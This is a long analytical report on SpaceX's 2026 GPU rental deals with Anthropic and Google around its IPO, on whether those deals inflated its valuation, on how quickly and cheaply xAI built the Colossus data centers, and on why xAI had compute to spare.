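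Analysts told Roytburg that the Anthropic deal had everything to do with the coming prospectus, because it gave SpaceX a famous AI customer that it hadn't had a week earlier. While SpaceX was trying to raise $75 billion, Virginia Business described its Google deal as "strengthening its AI narrative." The February merger had already looked to several analysts more like a financial move than a technical one, according to aninformedcitizen in *The Circuit*.

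The sums were large enough to change investors' forecasts. Before SpaceX published the price, Antoine Chkaiban estimated that Anthropic would pay $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but the fee in the prospectus was $15 billion. Together the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year. SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

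### How rent can raise a valuation

Investors often value a company by multiplying its expected yearly earnings by a number called an earnings multiple, which is higher for companies they expect to grow quickly. Roytburg reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon trade at about twice the multiple of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. A company expected to earn $10 billion would be worth $200 billion at a multiple of 20 and $400 billion at 40. A rental contract could raise SpaceX's value both by adding to its earnings and by leading investors to apply a cloud company's multiple to all its earnings.

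SpaceX was losing money, so investors had to rely on forecasts, which gave a persuasive story more influence. Sacra's *CoreWeave of space* contrasted valuation multiples of 0.3 to 1 for a launch company with more than 30 for an infrastructure company like Nvidia. Sacra was writing about data centers in orbit, but rented data centers in Memphis support the same comparison and already had paying customers.

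SpaceX encouraged investors to see it this way. In its June 1 filing, SpaceX called renting out compute while also using it for Grok a "dual monetization strategy". According to thetranscriptdesk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*, investors on a podcast about the IPO discussed "Elon Web Services", a play on Amazon Web Services.

But the rentals weakened another part of SpaceX's pitch. In its June 1 filing, SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion was AI applications for businesses and only $2.4 trillion was AI infrastructure. Renting GPUs to the developers of Claude and Gemini made it harder to believe that Grok would win much of the applications market. If SpaceX had cared only about its IPO story, it would have had a reason to hesitate over these deals.

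### The offer price

There is no sign that the deals raised the offer price above what SpaceX wanted before signing them. In April, it hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). In June, it sold its shares at $135 each. That price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, based on the count of about 13.08 billion post-IPO shares in *S-1/A#2*, its revised prospectus of June 3. That valuation is close to the bottom of the range SpaceX had sought on April 1.

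SpaceX did not raise its IPO price after disclosing the Google deal. *Silicon Valley's Biggest Payday. Yet!* (Malik, 2026) gave the price as $135 on June 4, a day before the disclosure. SpaceX had some room to raise it, since its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), published in Europe on the day of the Google deal, set a maximum of $162. SpaceX's managers almost certainly knew that Google was about to sign when they chose $135, so they may have taken the deal into account.

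The rentals may still have raised SpaceX's IPO price by giving investors evidence that its expensive data centers could earn money. Nobody can measure this effect, because the shares were not yet trading when SpaceX announced the deals.

No existing shareholder sold in the IPO, so Google and Musk could not profit by selling at the offer price. SpaceX issued about 556 million new shares and raised $75 billion, the largest IPO ever, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. The company itself benefited from a high price. If the deals raised the offer price by 10 percent, buyers paid SpaceX about $6.8 billion more for the same shares.

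### Are the deals circular?

In circular finance, a company helps fund its own customers. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's GPUs. The chip maker can report $10 billion in sales, but it supplied the money, so the sales are weak evidence of demand.

Google's deal with SpaceX isn't circular in this way. SpaceX has disclosed no loan to Google or investment in it, and Google can easily pay the rent from its own business. The only thing that might flow back to Google is a gain on its SpaceX shares. Nvidia's guarantees for its cloud customers are much closer to circular finance.

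The Google contract is better described as a deal between a company and one of its large shareholders. Such deals deserve suspicion because the shareholder may agree to a price that an unrelated customer would refuse. If Google overpaid, its parent company, Alphabet, bore the cost, and all of SpaceX's shareholders benefited.

### Could Google profit from its own rent?

Alderson thought Google had an incentive to "juice the valuation of the IPO". The strength of that incentive depends on how much of SpaceX Google owns. Bloomberg Law reported that Google held 6.11 percent at the end of 2025, but the merger with xAI and the IPO both added new shares and reduced its percentage. *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO* (Mullick, 2026) put the stake at roughly 5 percent in July.

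The latest figure for Alphabet's stake is lower. Alphabet held 555,043,560 SpaceX shares on September 30, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). That is 4.2 percent of the 13.08 billion shares, or slightly less after counting the shares SpaceX issued to buy Cursor.

To recover its rent through its shares alone, Google would need the deal to raise SpaceX's total value by this amount:

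Break-even gain = Google's cost ÷ Google's share of SpaceX

One year's rent is $11 billion. For a stake of 5 to 6 percent to gain that much, the deal would have to add $184 billion to $221 billion to SpaceX's value. For the actual stake of 4.2 percent, it would have to add $260 billion, or about $20 per share.

That calculation overstates how much Google would need to recover for the scheme to work. Google has committed to only six months at the full fee. It also gets the use of 110,000 GPUs, so it would need to recover only what it pays above their market price.

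| What Google would have to recover | Cost | Gain needed in SpaceX's value | Share of the IPO valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the whole contract | $30.4 billion | $715 billion | 41% |
| One year's rent | $11.0 billion | $260 billion | 15% |
| Six months' rent, the minimum | $5.5 billion | $130 billion | 7% |
| Six months' overpayment, if the GPUs are B200s at early September rents | $2.4–2.9 billion | $58–67 billion | 3–4% |

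If Google got B200s, about half of its fee was a premium over the market rent, and a 3 to 4 percent rise in SpaceX's value would have repaid that premium. If it got B300s, it may have paid no premium. Google could therefore have gained from paying somewhat too much for GPUs it needed.

Renting GPUs it did not need would have been a much worse bet for Google. It would certainly have had to pay at least $5.5 billion, and would have gained only about 4 cents for every dollar the deal added to SpaceX's value. Google would therefore have needed the deal to add about $130 billion just to break even. A gain that large was possible for a company whose IPO valuation was 94 times its 2025 revenue, but it would also have had to last until Google could sell its shares.

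Google doesn't seem to have sold any of its SpaceX shares. Its stake was worth $94.1 billion after the IPO, but it could not yet sell most of the shares (Dina, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*, 2026). Alphabet then added to its holding in the third quarter (金融界, *Alphabet Q3持仓出炉*, 2026). Restrictions on selling may still have covered some of the shares, so this is only weak evidence that Google wasn't hoping for a quick profit.

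Any early gain has since shrunk. The fall in SpaceX's shares reduced Alphabet's third-quarter earnings by 55 cents per share, according to *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). Alphabet's stake in SpaceX was worth about $71 billion at the late-November share price.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Alderson's other suspected motive, putting pressure on OpenAI while Musk was suing its leaders, is unrelated to the IPO. Musk's opinion of Anthropic had changed quickly. Roytburg noted that Musk called the company "evil" in February but said in May that nobody there had "set off my evil detector". In his April testimony, Musk ranked Anthropic first among AI developers and OpenAI second, according to aninformedcitizen.

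However, if Musk's main aim had been to hurt OpenAI, he would have had more reason to offer Anthropic a low price and a long commitment. SpaceX instead charged it $15 billion a year and kept the right to end the contract at short notice. Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", though it is unclear whether the contract allows this.

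All three of SpaceX's known tenants compete with OpenAI, but so does almost any company that needs GPUs on this scale. A refusal to rent to OpenAI would be more revealing, though there is no report that OpenAI ever asked. Musk may well have liked making trouble for OpenAI, but $15 billion a year for GPUs that xAI could spare was reason enough to accept the deals.

### What happened after the IPO

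By the end of September, SpaceX had booked about $6.5 billion from its largest customer, almost certainly Anthropic, and Anthropic had agreed to increase its monthly fee to $3.1 billion. Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 1, according to 黄. This suggests the contracts were not for show, since Anthropic and Google would then probably have paid little and lost interest after the June 12 IPO.

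Anthropic was also looking for GPUs elsewhere. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited reports that Anthropic was discussing leasing up to $10 billion of computing power from Meta over two years. Meta has been public since 2012, so Anthropic's interest in renting from it had nothing to do with an IPO.

SpaceX's own disclosures also count against the suspicion. Its first prospectus left out Anthropic's lock-in, and the company's chief executive called the deal a 180-day lease two weeks before the shares began trading. A company trying to make its rent look permanent would be unlikely to do either. The short notice did, however, help SpaceX's case with the SEC.

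After the IPO, SpaceX still had good reason to want a high share price. It paid for Cursor in August with $60 billion of stock, and the number of shares depended on their average price over the seven trading days before the purchase closed. SpaceX would have had to issue 480 million shares at $125 each, but only 267 million at $225. Yet in August it told investors only about an extra $6.7 billion from an unnamed customer. They didn't learn the size of Anthropic's larger deal until October, when Anthropic disclosed it.

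The share price is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The shares opened at $150 and ended their first day up 19 percent (Condon, *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream*, 2026). They later rose above $225 (Brown, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225*, 2026). By August 3 they were down to about $115. They gained 9.4 percent the next day and closed at $125.33, still below the offer price (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*). They were back at $145.23 in late October but had fallen to $127.44 by November 27 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026).

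Much of this had to do with how little of the company, only about 4 percent, was available to trade at first. 黄 expected index funds to buy 17 to 25 percent of those shares within about three weeks, which would push the price up before demand faded. On August 6, SpaceX was due to release up to 911.5 million more shares for trading, well over the number it had sold in the IPO.

Investors had also become warier of AI spending. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha told Axios that worries about overbuilding AI data centers had contributed to the fall. Investors now had a reason to sell SpaceX's shares because of the same business that was supposed to earn it a higher multiple. Any plan to lift the price with rental deals therefore failed in the longer run, but the fall doesn't prove that there was no such plan.

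### Well-timed deals or empty ones?

A contract has no commercial purpose if the customer doesn't need what it is paying for or gets its money back some other way. A well-timed contract is one both companies would have signed anyway, though perhaps a few months later or at a slightly different price. Contracts with no commercial purpose would have been much riskier for buyers of SpaceX's shares, because the rent would have disappeared after the IPO.

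Anthropic's contract is genuine. Anthropic has no known stake in SpaceX, and the rent added to its losses shortly before it tried to sell its own shares. It needed the GPUs to serve its customers, and it rented more instead of ending the deal.

The Google deal leaves more room for doubt. Google owns SpaceX shares, one of its executives sits on SpaceX's board, and it may have agreed to a high price. It would not pay the full fee until October, so it could perhaps have signed a week or two later, after the IPO. But SpaceX may have needed the time to install the GPUs, and Google had a use for them. The most plausible suspicion is that Google's stake made it more willing to sign quickly and less inclined to bargain.

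The evidence is still incomplete because neither customer can give notice under the current terms before January 2027. In May, Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the Anthropic deal had an 80 percent chance of still existing in two years, and that the main risk was Musk changing his mind.

If Google leaves in April because its own data centers have opened, that will fit its description of the deal as "bridge capacity". If Google instead left at the first opportunity and then rented similar GPUs from another company at a similar price, the deal would look much more like one arranged to raise SpaceX's value before its IPO.

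## Can SpaceX build data centers faster and more cheaply than its rivals?

SpaceX can build data centers faster than its rivals, but probably not much more cheaply. At Colossus 2, xAI had cooling in place for the first 200 megawatts of computers within six months, while a comparable site for OpenAI took 15 months. Alderson was therefore right that xAI had an advantage in construction. But much of that advantage came from running gas turbines without air permits and opening sites without backup equipment, and both have since caused trouble for SpaceX.

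### How xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days

The owner of a large new data center usually has to find land, wait for a utility to connect it to the grid, and put up a building before installing any computers. In 2024 xAI avoided most of this work by refitting an old factory to house Colossus 1. Only what went inside the building was new, although Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) wrote in *xAI's Colossus 2*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that xAI had built Colossus 1 "from scratch".

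Electricity was the harder problem. xAI generated power next to the building with gas turbines instead of waiting for the utility. Much of this equipment came from rental companies, which could deliver it sooner than a manufacturer could build new turbines. By September 2025, one rental company, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had about 240 megawatts of turbines at Colossus 1, which draws about 300 megawatts in total.

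Turbines alone can't adjust their output quickly enough for AI training. Thousands of GPUs calculate at full power, then pause together to exchange results, so the demand for electricity can swing by many megawatts within a second. xAI therefore pairs its turbines with Megapacks, large Tesla batteries that absorb surplus electricity when demand drops and release it when demand rises.

xAI also hired thousands of contractors and had them work in parallel. Crews laid cooling pipes, electrical wiring and network cables in the same area at the same time, according to 杨, in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a summary of reporting by The Information. On an ordinary site, one crew would finish before the next began. Parallel work is faster, but crews get in each other's way and engineers have less time to find mistakes.

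Nvidia had to deliver 100,000 GPUs within those four months. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the result "superhuman". Huang was praising a large customer, but he had also seen more of these projects than almost anyone.

### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

xAI began Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, when it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis and two neighboring sites. By August 22, Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of computers, or 110,000 GB200s. They calculated that Oracle, the developer Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to reach the same stage. Those three companies are behind the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, in Abilene, Texas.

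The comparison makes xAI look somewhat faster than it was, because xAI started with a finished warehouse, whereas Oracle and Crusoe had to put up new buildings. In addition, chillers show only that a site is nearly ready for computers, and Ontiveros and colleagues noted that GPUs start work some time after their data center is finished. Still, xAI had installed some racks of computers by July, not long after the chillers.

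Residents and officials in Memphis had objected to the turbines at Colossus 1, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber said that xAI would not put any at the new site. xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines from it to Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulators soon allowed xAI to run turbines in Southaven for up to 12 months without a permit.

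The plant grew quickly. Ontiveros and colleagues saw seven 35-megawatt turbines operating in September 2025. Solaris, whose joint venture with xAI was to own most of the equipment, expected to have just over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. But Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that by July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven and the plant's capacity had reached about 1.8 gigawatts, which rivals Mississippi's largest power plants.

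### From 0.4 to 1.7 gigawatts

SpaceX reports its compute as "nameplate" capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX calculates this by multiplying the number of GPUs installed at the end of a quarter by the power each one draws, including its share of the power used by the rest of the computer. The figure leaves out cooling and power losses, so the sites need more electricity than the nameplate capacity. It also includes every installed GPU, whether or not a customer is using it.

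By this measure, SpaceX's compute more than tripled in the year to June 2026. The latest published count is 1.7 gigawatts as of September 30 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand*, 2026).

| Date | Nameplate capacity | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 gigawatts | Reported | SpaceX |
| September 2025 | 0.6 gigawatts | Reported | Cape Fear Advisors |
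| March 2026 | 1.0 gigawatts | Reported | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts | Reported | SpaceX |
| September 2026 | 1.7 gigawatts | Reported | EconoTimes |
| December 2026 | Over 2 gigawatts | Forecast in August | SpaceX |
| December 2026 | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | Forecast in October | EconoTimes |
| December 2027 | Closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 | Forecast in August | SpaceX |
| December 2027 | At least 13 gigawatts | Forecast in October | Cape Fear Advisors |

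SpaceX raised its targets in October even though its growth had slowed from 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter to 0.3 in the third. To reach the new target for December 2026, it has to add 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts in one quarter. That is possible if it brings GPUs online at the pace it described to investors, about 200,000 GB300s (a recent Nvidia system) a month. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that 200,000 to 220,000 GB300s a month would add 0.28 to 0.44 gigawatts a month. Bret Johnsen's forecast for the end of October was also well above the September count, though transcripts of the call differ on whether he said 2.2 gigawatts or nearly 2.

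The target for 2027 is far harder to believe. Musk said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of that year. To get there, SpaceX would have to add about 0.85 gigawatts a month in 2027, more than eight times its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at $225 billion or more, over twice the cash and securities SpaceX held in June. It also estimated SpaceX's purchases would equal 29 to 58 percent of Nvidia's current annual revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16 percent.

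Even the more modest August target could require over two million of Nvidia's coming Rubin GPUs, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Musk said in August that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia for a very significant share of its 2027 output. He also wanted projects under way for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, and expected about 15 gigawatts to be ready by the end of 2027. But two people told The Information that SpaceX has repeatedly postponed new data centers outside the Memphis area, including in Texas, 黄 reported. SpaceX will probably grow quickly in 2027 but still fall far short of 13 gigawatts.

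### The deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt

Morningstar reported that an earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. This is the most impressive evidence that SpaceX builds cheaply, but SpaceX deleted the figure before publication, so it never had to defend it to investors.

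The $2.7 million figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. If it is a quarter of the benchmark, the benchmark is about $11 million. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, the building and power equipment cost $13 million per megawatt and the computers another $28 million, so the benchmark fits a data center without computers. The figure may also exclude the turbines, since xAI rented many of them and shared ownership of others with Solaris.

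A saving of this kind would be about $8 million per megawatt compared with the benchmark, or $10 million compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's model. That is a fifth to a quarter of his $41 million total. The rest of the money goes mainly to Nvidia and other suppliers of computers, and SpaceX's skill at refitting warehouses doesn't lower their prices.

| Site or estimate | Cost per megawatt | What it includes | Source |
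|---|---|---|---|
| First two clusters at Colossus 2 | $2.7 million | Probably the building, power and cooling only | Morningstar |
| SpaceX, all AI sites | $22.5–34.5 million | Chips and buildings | Cape Fear Advisors |
| CoreWeave | About $30 million | Chips and buildings | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Nscale | $28.1 million | Equipment only | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Nscale's Monarch site | About $37 million | Chips and buildings | Cape Fear Advisors |
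| Industry estimate | $21–31 million | Chips and buildings | Kohli and colleagues |
| Model 200-megawatt AI site | $41 million | Chips and buildings | Van Nieuwerburgh |

At the low end of its range, SpaceX would be 20% to 40% cheaper than the two neoclouds, but that estimate relies on a forecast. Cape Fear Advisors calculated it from the lowest spending and the highest capacity that SpaceX predicted for the fourth quarter. The high end divides all of SpaceX's AI capex since 2023 by the capacity it had in September. That overstates the cost by including money spent on unfinished sites, though it also leaves out the cost of equipment that SpaceX leases.

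Measuring over a longer period is fairer, because SpaceX often pays for machines a quarter or two before it switches them on. SpaceX spent $32.2 billion on AI in the second and third quarters. Johnsen forecast total capex of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter. If AI's share of capex stays the same, about $29 billion to $34 billion of that would go to AI. If SpaceX spends that much and reaches 2.5 to 3 gigawatts, it will have spent $31 million to $44 million for each megawatt it added between April and December.

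Those costs are no lower than CoreWeave's and close to those in Van Nieuwerburgh's model. Some of the spending may be for machines that will start running in 2027, so SpaceX could yet prove cheaper. For now, the evidence supports a large saving on buildings and at most a modest one on complete data centers.

### What nine months are worth

Finishing early is probably worth about as much to SpaceX as building cheaply. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, Gaffney reported. At that rate, opening a 200-megawatt site nine months early would bring in an extra $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, about the same as SpaceX's apparent saving on the building.

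But Google pays SpaceX far more than Cleanview's estimate. At Google's price, opening nine months early is worth about $8.3 billion, roughly the cost of the whole site. This explains why SpaceX would accept expensive rented turbines, overtime and some wasted work. The advantage therefore depends on the shortage. If rents fall by half, so does the value of opening early, while the legal and technical problems remain.

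### The lawsuit over the turbines

That speed has caused problems for people in Southaven. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake at night. xAI put up a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to reduce the constant drone.

The turbines also pollute the air. Opponents allege that the plant emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The court has not yet ruled on these figures.

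A power plant this large would normally need an air permit, which can limit its emissions and require pollution controls. Mississippi had allowed xAI to run the turbines for a year without one by treating them as portable equipment. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private groups enforce the law when regulators do not. It argued that dozens of turbines feeding one data center amount to an unpermitted power plant.

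The Trump administration sided with xAI. A few days after SpaceX's IPO in June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court in a sworn statement that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national-security work.

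In October the judge rejected the government's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026), and then xAI's own motion to dismiss. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that the second ruling confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. Neither ruling decided whether xAI had broken the law, and neither ordered it to switch anything off, so the case now moves on to those questions.

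xAI can point out that state regulators agreed to the arrangement. That defense gets weaker with time, because the turbines that were already running in September 2025 have had their 12 months. By now xAI would have needed permits for them or replacements. The number of turbines doesn't help either. State regulators counted more than twice as many as xAI had previously acknowledged.

A shutdown could put more than $3 billion of SpaceX's monthly rent at risk. Anthropic and Google are due to pay $4.0 billion a month, and at $5 per GPU-hour, Colossus 1 would earn only about $0.8 billion of that. The rest probably depends on newer machines, most of them at Colossus 2. Courts can usually impose fines or set a deadline for installing pollution controls instead, and a judge may hesitate to cut off a site that the Pentagon calls important. SpaceX will more likely have to pay for cleaner equipment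 and build more slowly, but with this much rent at stake, even a small chance of losing power matters.

### Sites without backup power or cooling

Most data center operators install spare equipment, such as a second power line or cooling unit, to take over when the first fails. xAI planned to add much of this later. Four people told The Information that some sites ran for months without backup cooling or power, according to 黄's summary of *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*.

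The first two data centers opened with only a fraction of the spare equipment that hyperscalers use, so one broken part could bring down a whole cluster. Early on, frequent power cuts stopped xAI researchers' projects for hours and erased some of their progress in training models. Staff also had wide freedom to choose what to buy, and the resulting mix of equipment made the sites even less stable. Colossus 1 had a related problem with mismatched chips, which Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, gave as a reason for renting it out.

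These risks were easier to justify when xAI was the only user. A lab that loses a few hours of training can restart from its last saved copy of the model, and it may still benefit overall if it opened the site months early. Anthropic and Google use rented GPUs to serve paying customers, who notice an outage immediately, and both companies will soon be free to leave at short notice.

Around the start of September 2026, construction work accidentally damaged the power supply to a large SpaceX data center in Memphis. SpaceX said the failure took some Grok models offline and affected Anthropic and Google. Musk promised measures to prevent a repeat. The accident happened about a month before SpaceX's deadline for delivering Google's GPUs.

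By then Musk had replaced the people in charge. In late June Wesley Salandro, who had run production of SpaceX's Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft, took over from Dan Rowland as head of the data-center team. The heads of physical infrastructure, security, purchasing and finance left in the following weeks. SpaceX asked its rocket and Starlink engineers to volunteer for six to eight weeks in the data centers. More than 1,300 applied, and over 300 had joined by early September, 杨 reported. In October SpaceX was offering employees 20 percent extra pay for similar postings to Memphis and Southaven.

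The new managers are installing more backup systems, testing sites more thoroughly before they open and relying less on temporary power and cooling. They have also added layers of management and limited what staff can buy or decide on their own. The likely drawback is slower expansion, as the title of The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* suggests. The slower growth in the third quarter is consistent with this, though late chip deliveries could explain it equally well.

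### Musk's rocket engineers and the "little league team"

On the August investor call, Musk gave a different explanation of SpaceX's speed. He called data centers "a trivial problem" compared with reusable rockets, and likened SpaceX's engineers competing with other builders to the New York Yankees playing "a little league team". Sataua (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* that Musk named no rivals and that SpaceX was a newcomer to a business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had long dominated.

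The dates don't support Musk's account. xAI built Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 before SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and a rocket executive took charge of the data centers only in June. So rocket engineers can't be the reason for the 122-day build. So far they have mainly fixed problems left by the fast construction. The Memphis outage happened about a month after Musk called the work trivial.

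xAI's original team did show real engineering skill. It got an enormous number of GPUs to work together as one machine. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues still considered Colossus 1 the largest fully operational cluster of its kind, leaving aside Google, which trains models across several data centers. Coordinating thousands of contractors in one building is difficult too, and a less capable team would probably have finished late however many rules it ignored.

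But skill probably accounts for less than half of the nine-month lead over OpenAI's site. xAI saved time by starting with an existing warehouse and more by putting off backup equipment. The turbines mattered most, because without them the finished halls would have had no power. If Mississippi had made xAI wait nine months for air permits, xAI would have lost its lead.

### Can rivals copy it?

Rivals can copy most of these methods if they are willing to take the same risks. Any large company can buy a warehouse, rent turbines and pay contractors to work in parallel. Rivals also have more reason to generate their own power now that the grid is less dependable. In 2026 the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to cut off power to Amazon's Mississippi data centers at times of peak demand, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

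The supply of turbines is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 xAI accounted for 67 percent of the capacity that Solaris had on order or in use, which left little for anyone else. SpaceX now casts some of its own turbine blades. Its experience with rockets could give it a lasting advantage here, since rocket engines and gas turbines both need metal parts that withstand extreme heat.

Hyperscalers also have more to lose from an outage. Banks, hospitals and governments run on their clouds and expect them to stay up, so Amazon or Microsoft could hardly open a cloud site before installing backup power. They could do so at a site that only trains AI models, where an interruption delays training but doesn't cut off customers. SpaceX now has outside customers, so it is moving toward the hyperscalers' slower methods.

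Some of xAI's knowledge has already reached its competitors. An engineer who worked on the Southaven power site joined OpenAI in August, and someone who helped design the data centers now works on infrastructure at Anthropic.

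## Why did xAI have GPUs to spare, and how many are left for Grok?

xAI had GPUs to spare because it had moved Grok's training to newer machines at Colossus 2 and had too few Grok users to keep the older ones busy. Network problems and mismatched chips at Colossus 1 gave it another reason to move. In September 2026, after the rentals to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, xAI probably had between 216,000 and 326,000 GPUs left for itself, roughly a third to two fifths of the total. Nearly all of these are newer chips, so xAI kept at least two thirds of the compute it had in April, and possibly all of it.

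### Musk's explanation and Bloomberg's

The construction dates support Musk's statement in May that training had already moved to Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and company disclosures, measures compute in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak speed of one H100. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 278,000 H100-equivalents in January, 556,000 in April and 1.11 million in mid-June. Colossus 1 has about 250,000. When SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 in May, Colossus 2 was already more than twice as powerful, and it doubled again within weeks.

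xAI had wanted to keep using Colossus 1, which Musk did not mention. The Bloomberg report *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three data-center campuses working as one cluster. The other two were more than ten miles from Colossus 1. Delays on the connection, made worse by the aging network, slowed the work. Colossus 1 also had several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites were more uniform. SpaceX decided the building was worth more to other companies.

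These accounts are consistent, since Musk described where the training went and Bloomberg's sources explained why Colossus 1 wasn't used for it. The evidence that Colossus 1 has mixed chips is strong, because SpaceXAI itself listed three types when it announced the Anthropic deal. The claim of network trouble comes from Ludlow's unnamed sources, and SpaceX did not respond to his questions.

### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

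To train a large model, a developer splits each batch of text among many groups of GPUs, and each group works out parameter changes from its own share. The groups then exchange their results, average them and apply the same changes everywhere. Only then can the next step begin, because every group needs the updated model. The time for one step is therefore roughly:

Step time = time the slowest group needs for its share + time to exchange the results

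The investment bank Mirae Asset Securities estimated that Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as about 2.5 times as fast as either, so if every chip gets the same amount of work, the GB200s sit idle for 60 percent of each step, waiting for the slower chips, which engineers call stragglers.

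Running every chip at the pace of an H100 would waste only about 12 percent of Colossus 1's total speed, because fewer than a tenth of its chips are GB200s. Joining the site to Colossus 2, which had about 220,000 of the faster chips in April, would have wasted much more. If all 440,000 GPUs at the two sites had run at the pace of an H100, together they would have been about 20 percent slower than Colossus 2 alone.

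xAI could have avoided some of this by giving the H100s less work, or by training separate models at each site. The first option takes difficult software engineering, and the second gives up the advantage of one very large cluster. Either way, the older chips would have added less to Grok's training than their number suggests.

The network also adds delay, mostly because of the amount of data it has to carry. A signal crosses ten miles of optical fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone is a small problem when GPUs exchange data once per step. But a model with a trillion parameters produces about two terabytes of changes at each step, at two bytes per parameter. A connection that carries one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send them, and one that carries ten would need less than two. Google trains models across several data centers, which suggests that xAI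 could have solved this with a better network, but it would have had to spend time and money connecting its oldest chips.

### Why Claude can run on the same machines

Inference doesn't need this coordination. A small group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and answers a user's request without waiting for the thousands of other groups in the building. If one group has older chips, only its users wait a little longer. An operator can also send easier requests to the slower machines. Tom's Hardware made the same point about Anthropic, which mainly wanted Colossus 1 to serve Claude's existing customers.

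The technical faults of Colossus 1 explain why xAI didn't want it for training, but not why xAI had no other use for it. If Colossus 1 is good enough to serve Claude, it was good enough to serve Grok, so xAI could have moved all its inference there and freed the newer chips at Colossus 2 for training.

### Too few people using Grok

xAI most likely had GPUs to spare because Grok had too few users to need all of Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware mentioned reports that the data center had more capacity than Grok's users required. Saleem, in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic*, described xAI as "barely using any compute capacity", but gave no figures.

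The technical trouble and the surplus capacity go together, although Constantin's summary of Bloomberg's report treated them as alternatives. A cluster that no longer suits training becomes surplus unless the company has enough users to fill it with inference. Antoine Chkaiban put Grok's sales at less than $1 billion a year, which suggests that xAI did not. Mirae Asset estimated, before SpaceX had published its price, that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year in rent. Even if xAI could have found some use for the GPUs, it would have had trouble earning that much from Grok.

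The high price is a better explanation for why SpaceX then rented out part of Colossus 2. The network and the chip mix can't explain it, because Colossus 2 has the uniform, modern chips that xAI wanted for training. Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish Mash of GPUs* asked whether SpaceX was slowly abandoning its own model. But SpaceX could also have rented out these GPUs because new ones were arriving faster than xAI could use them.

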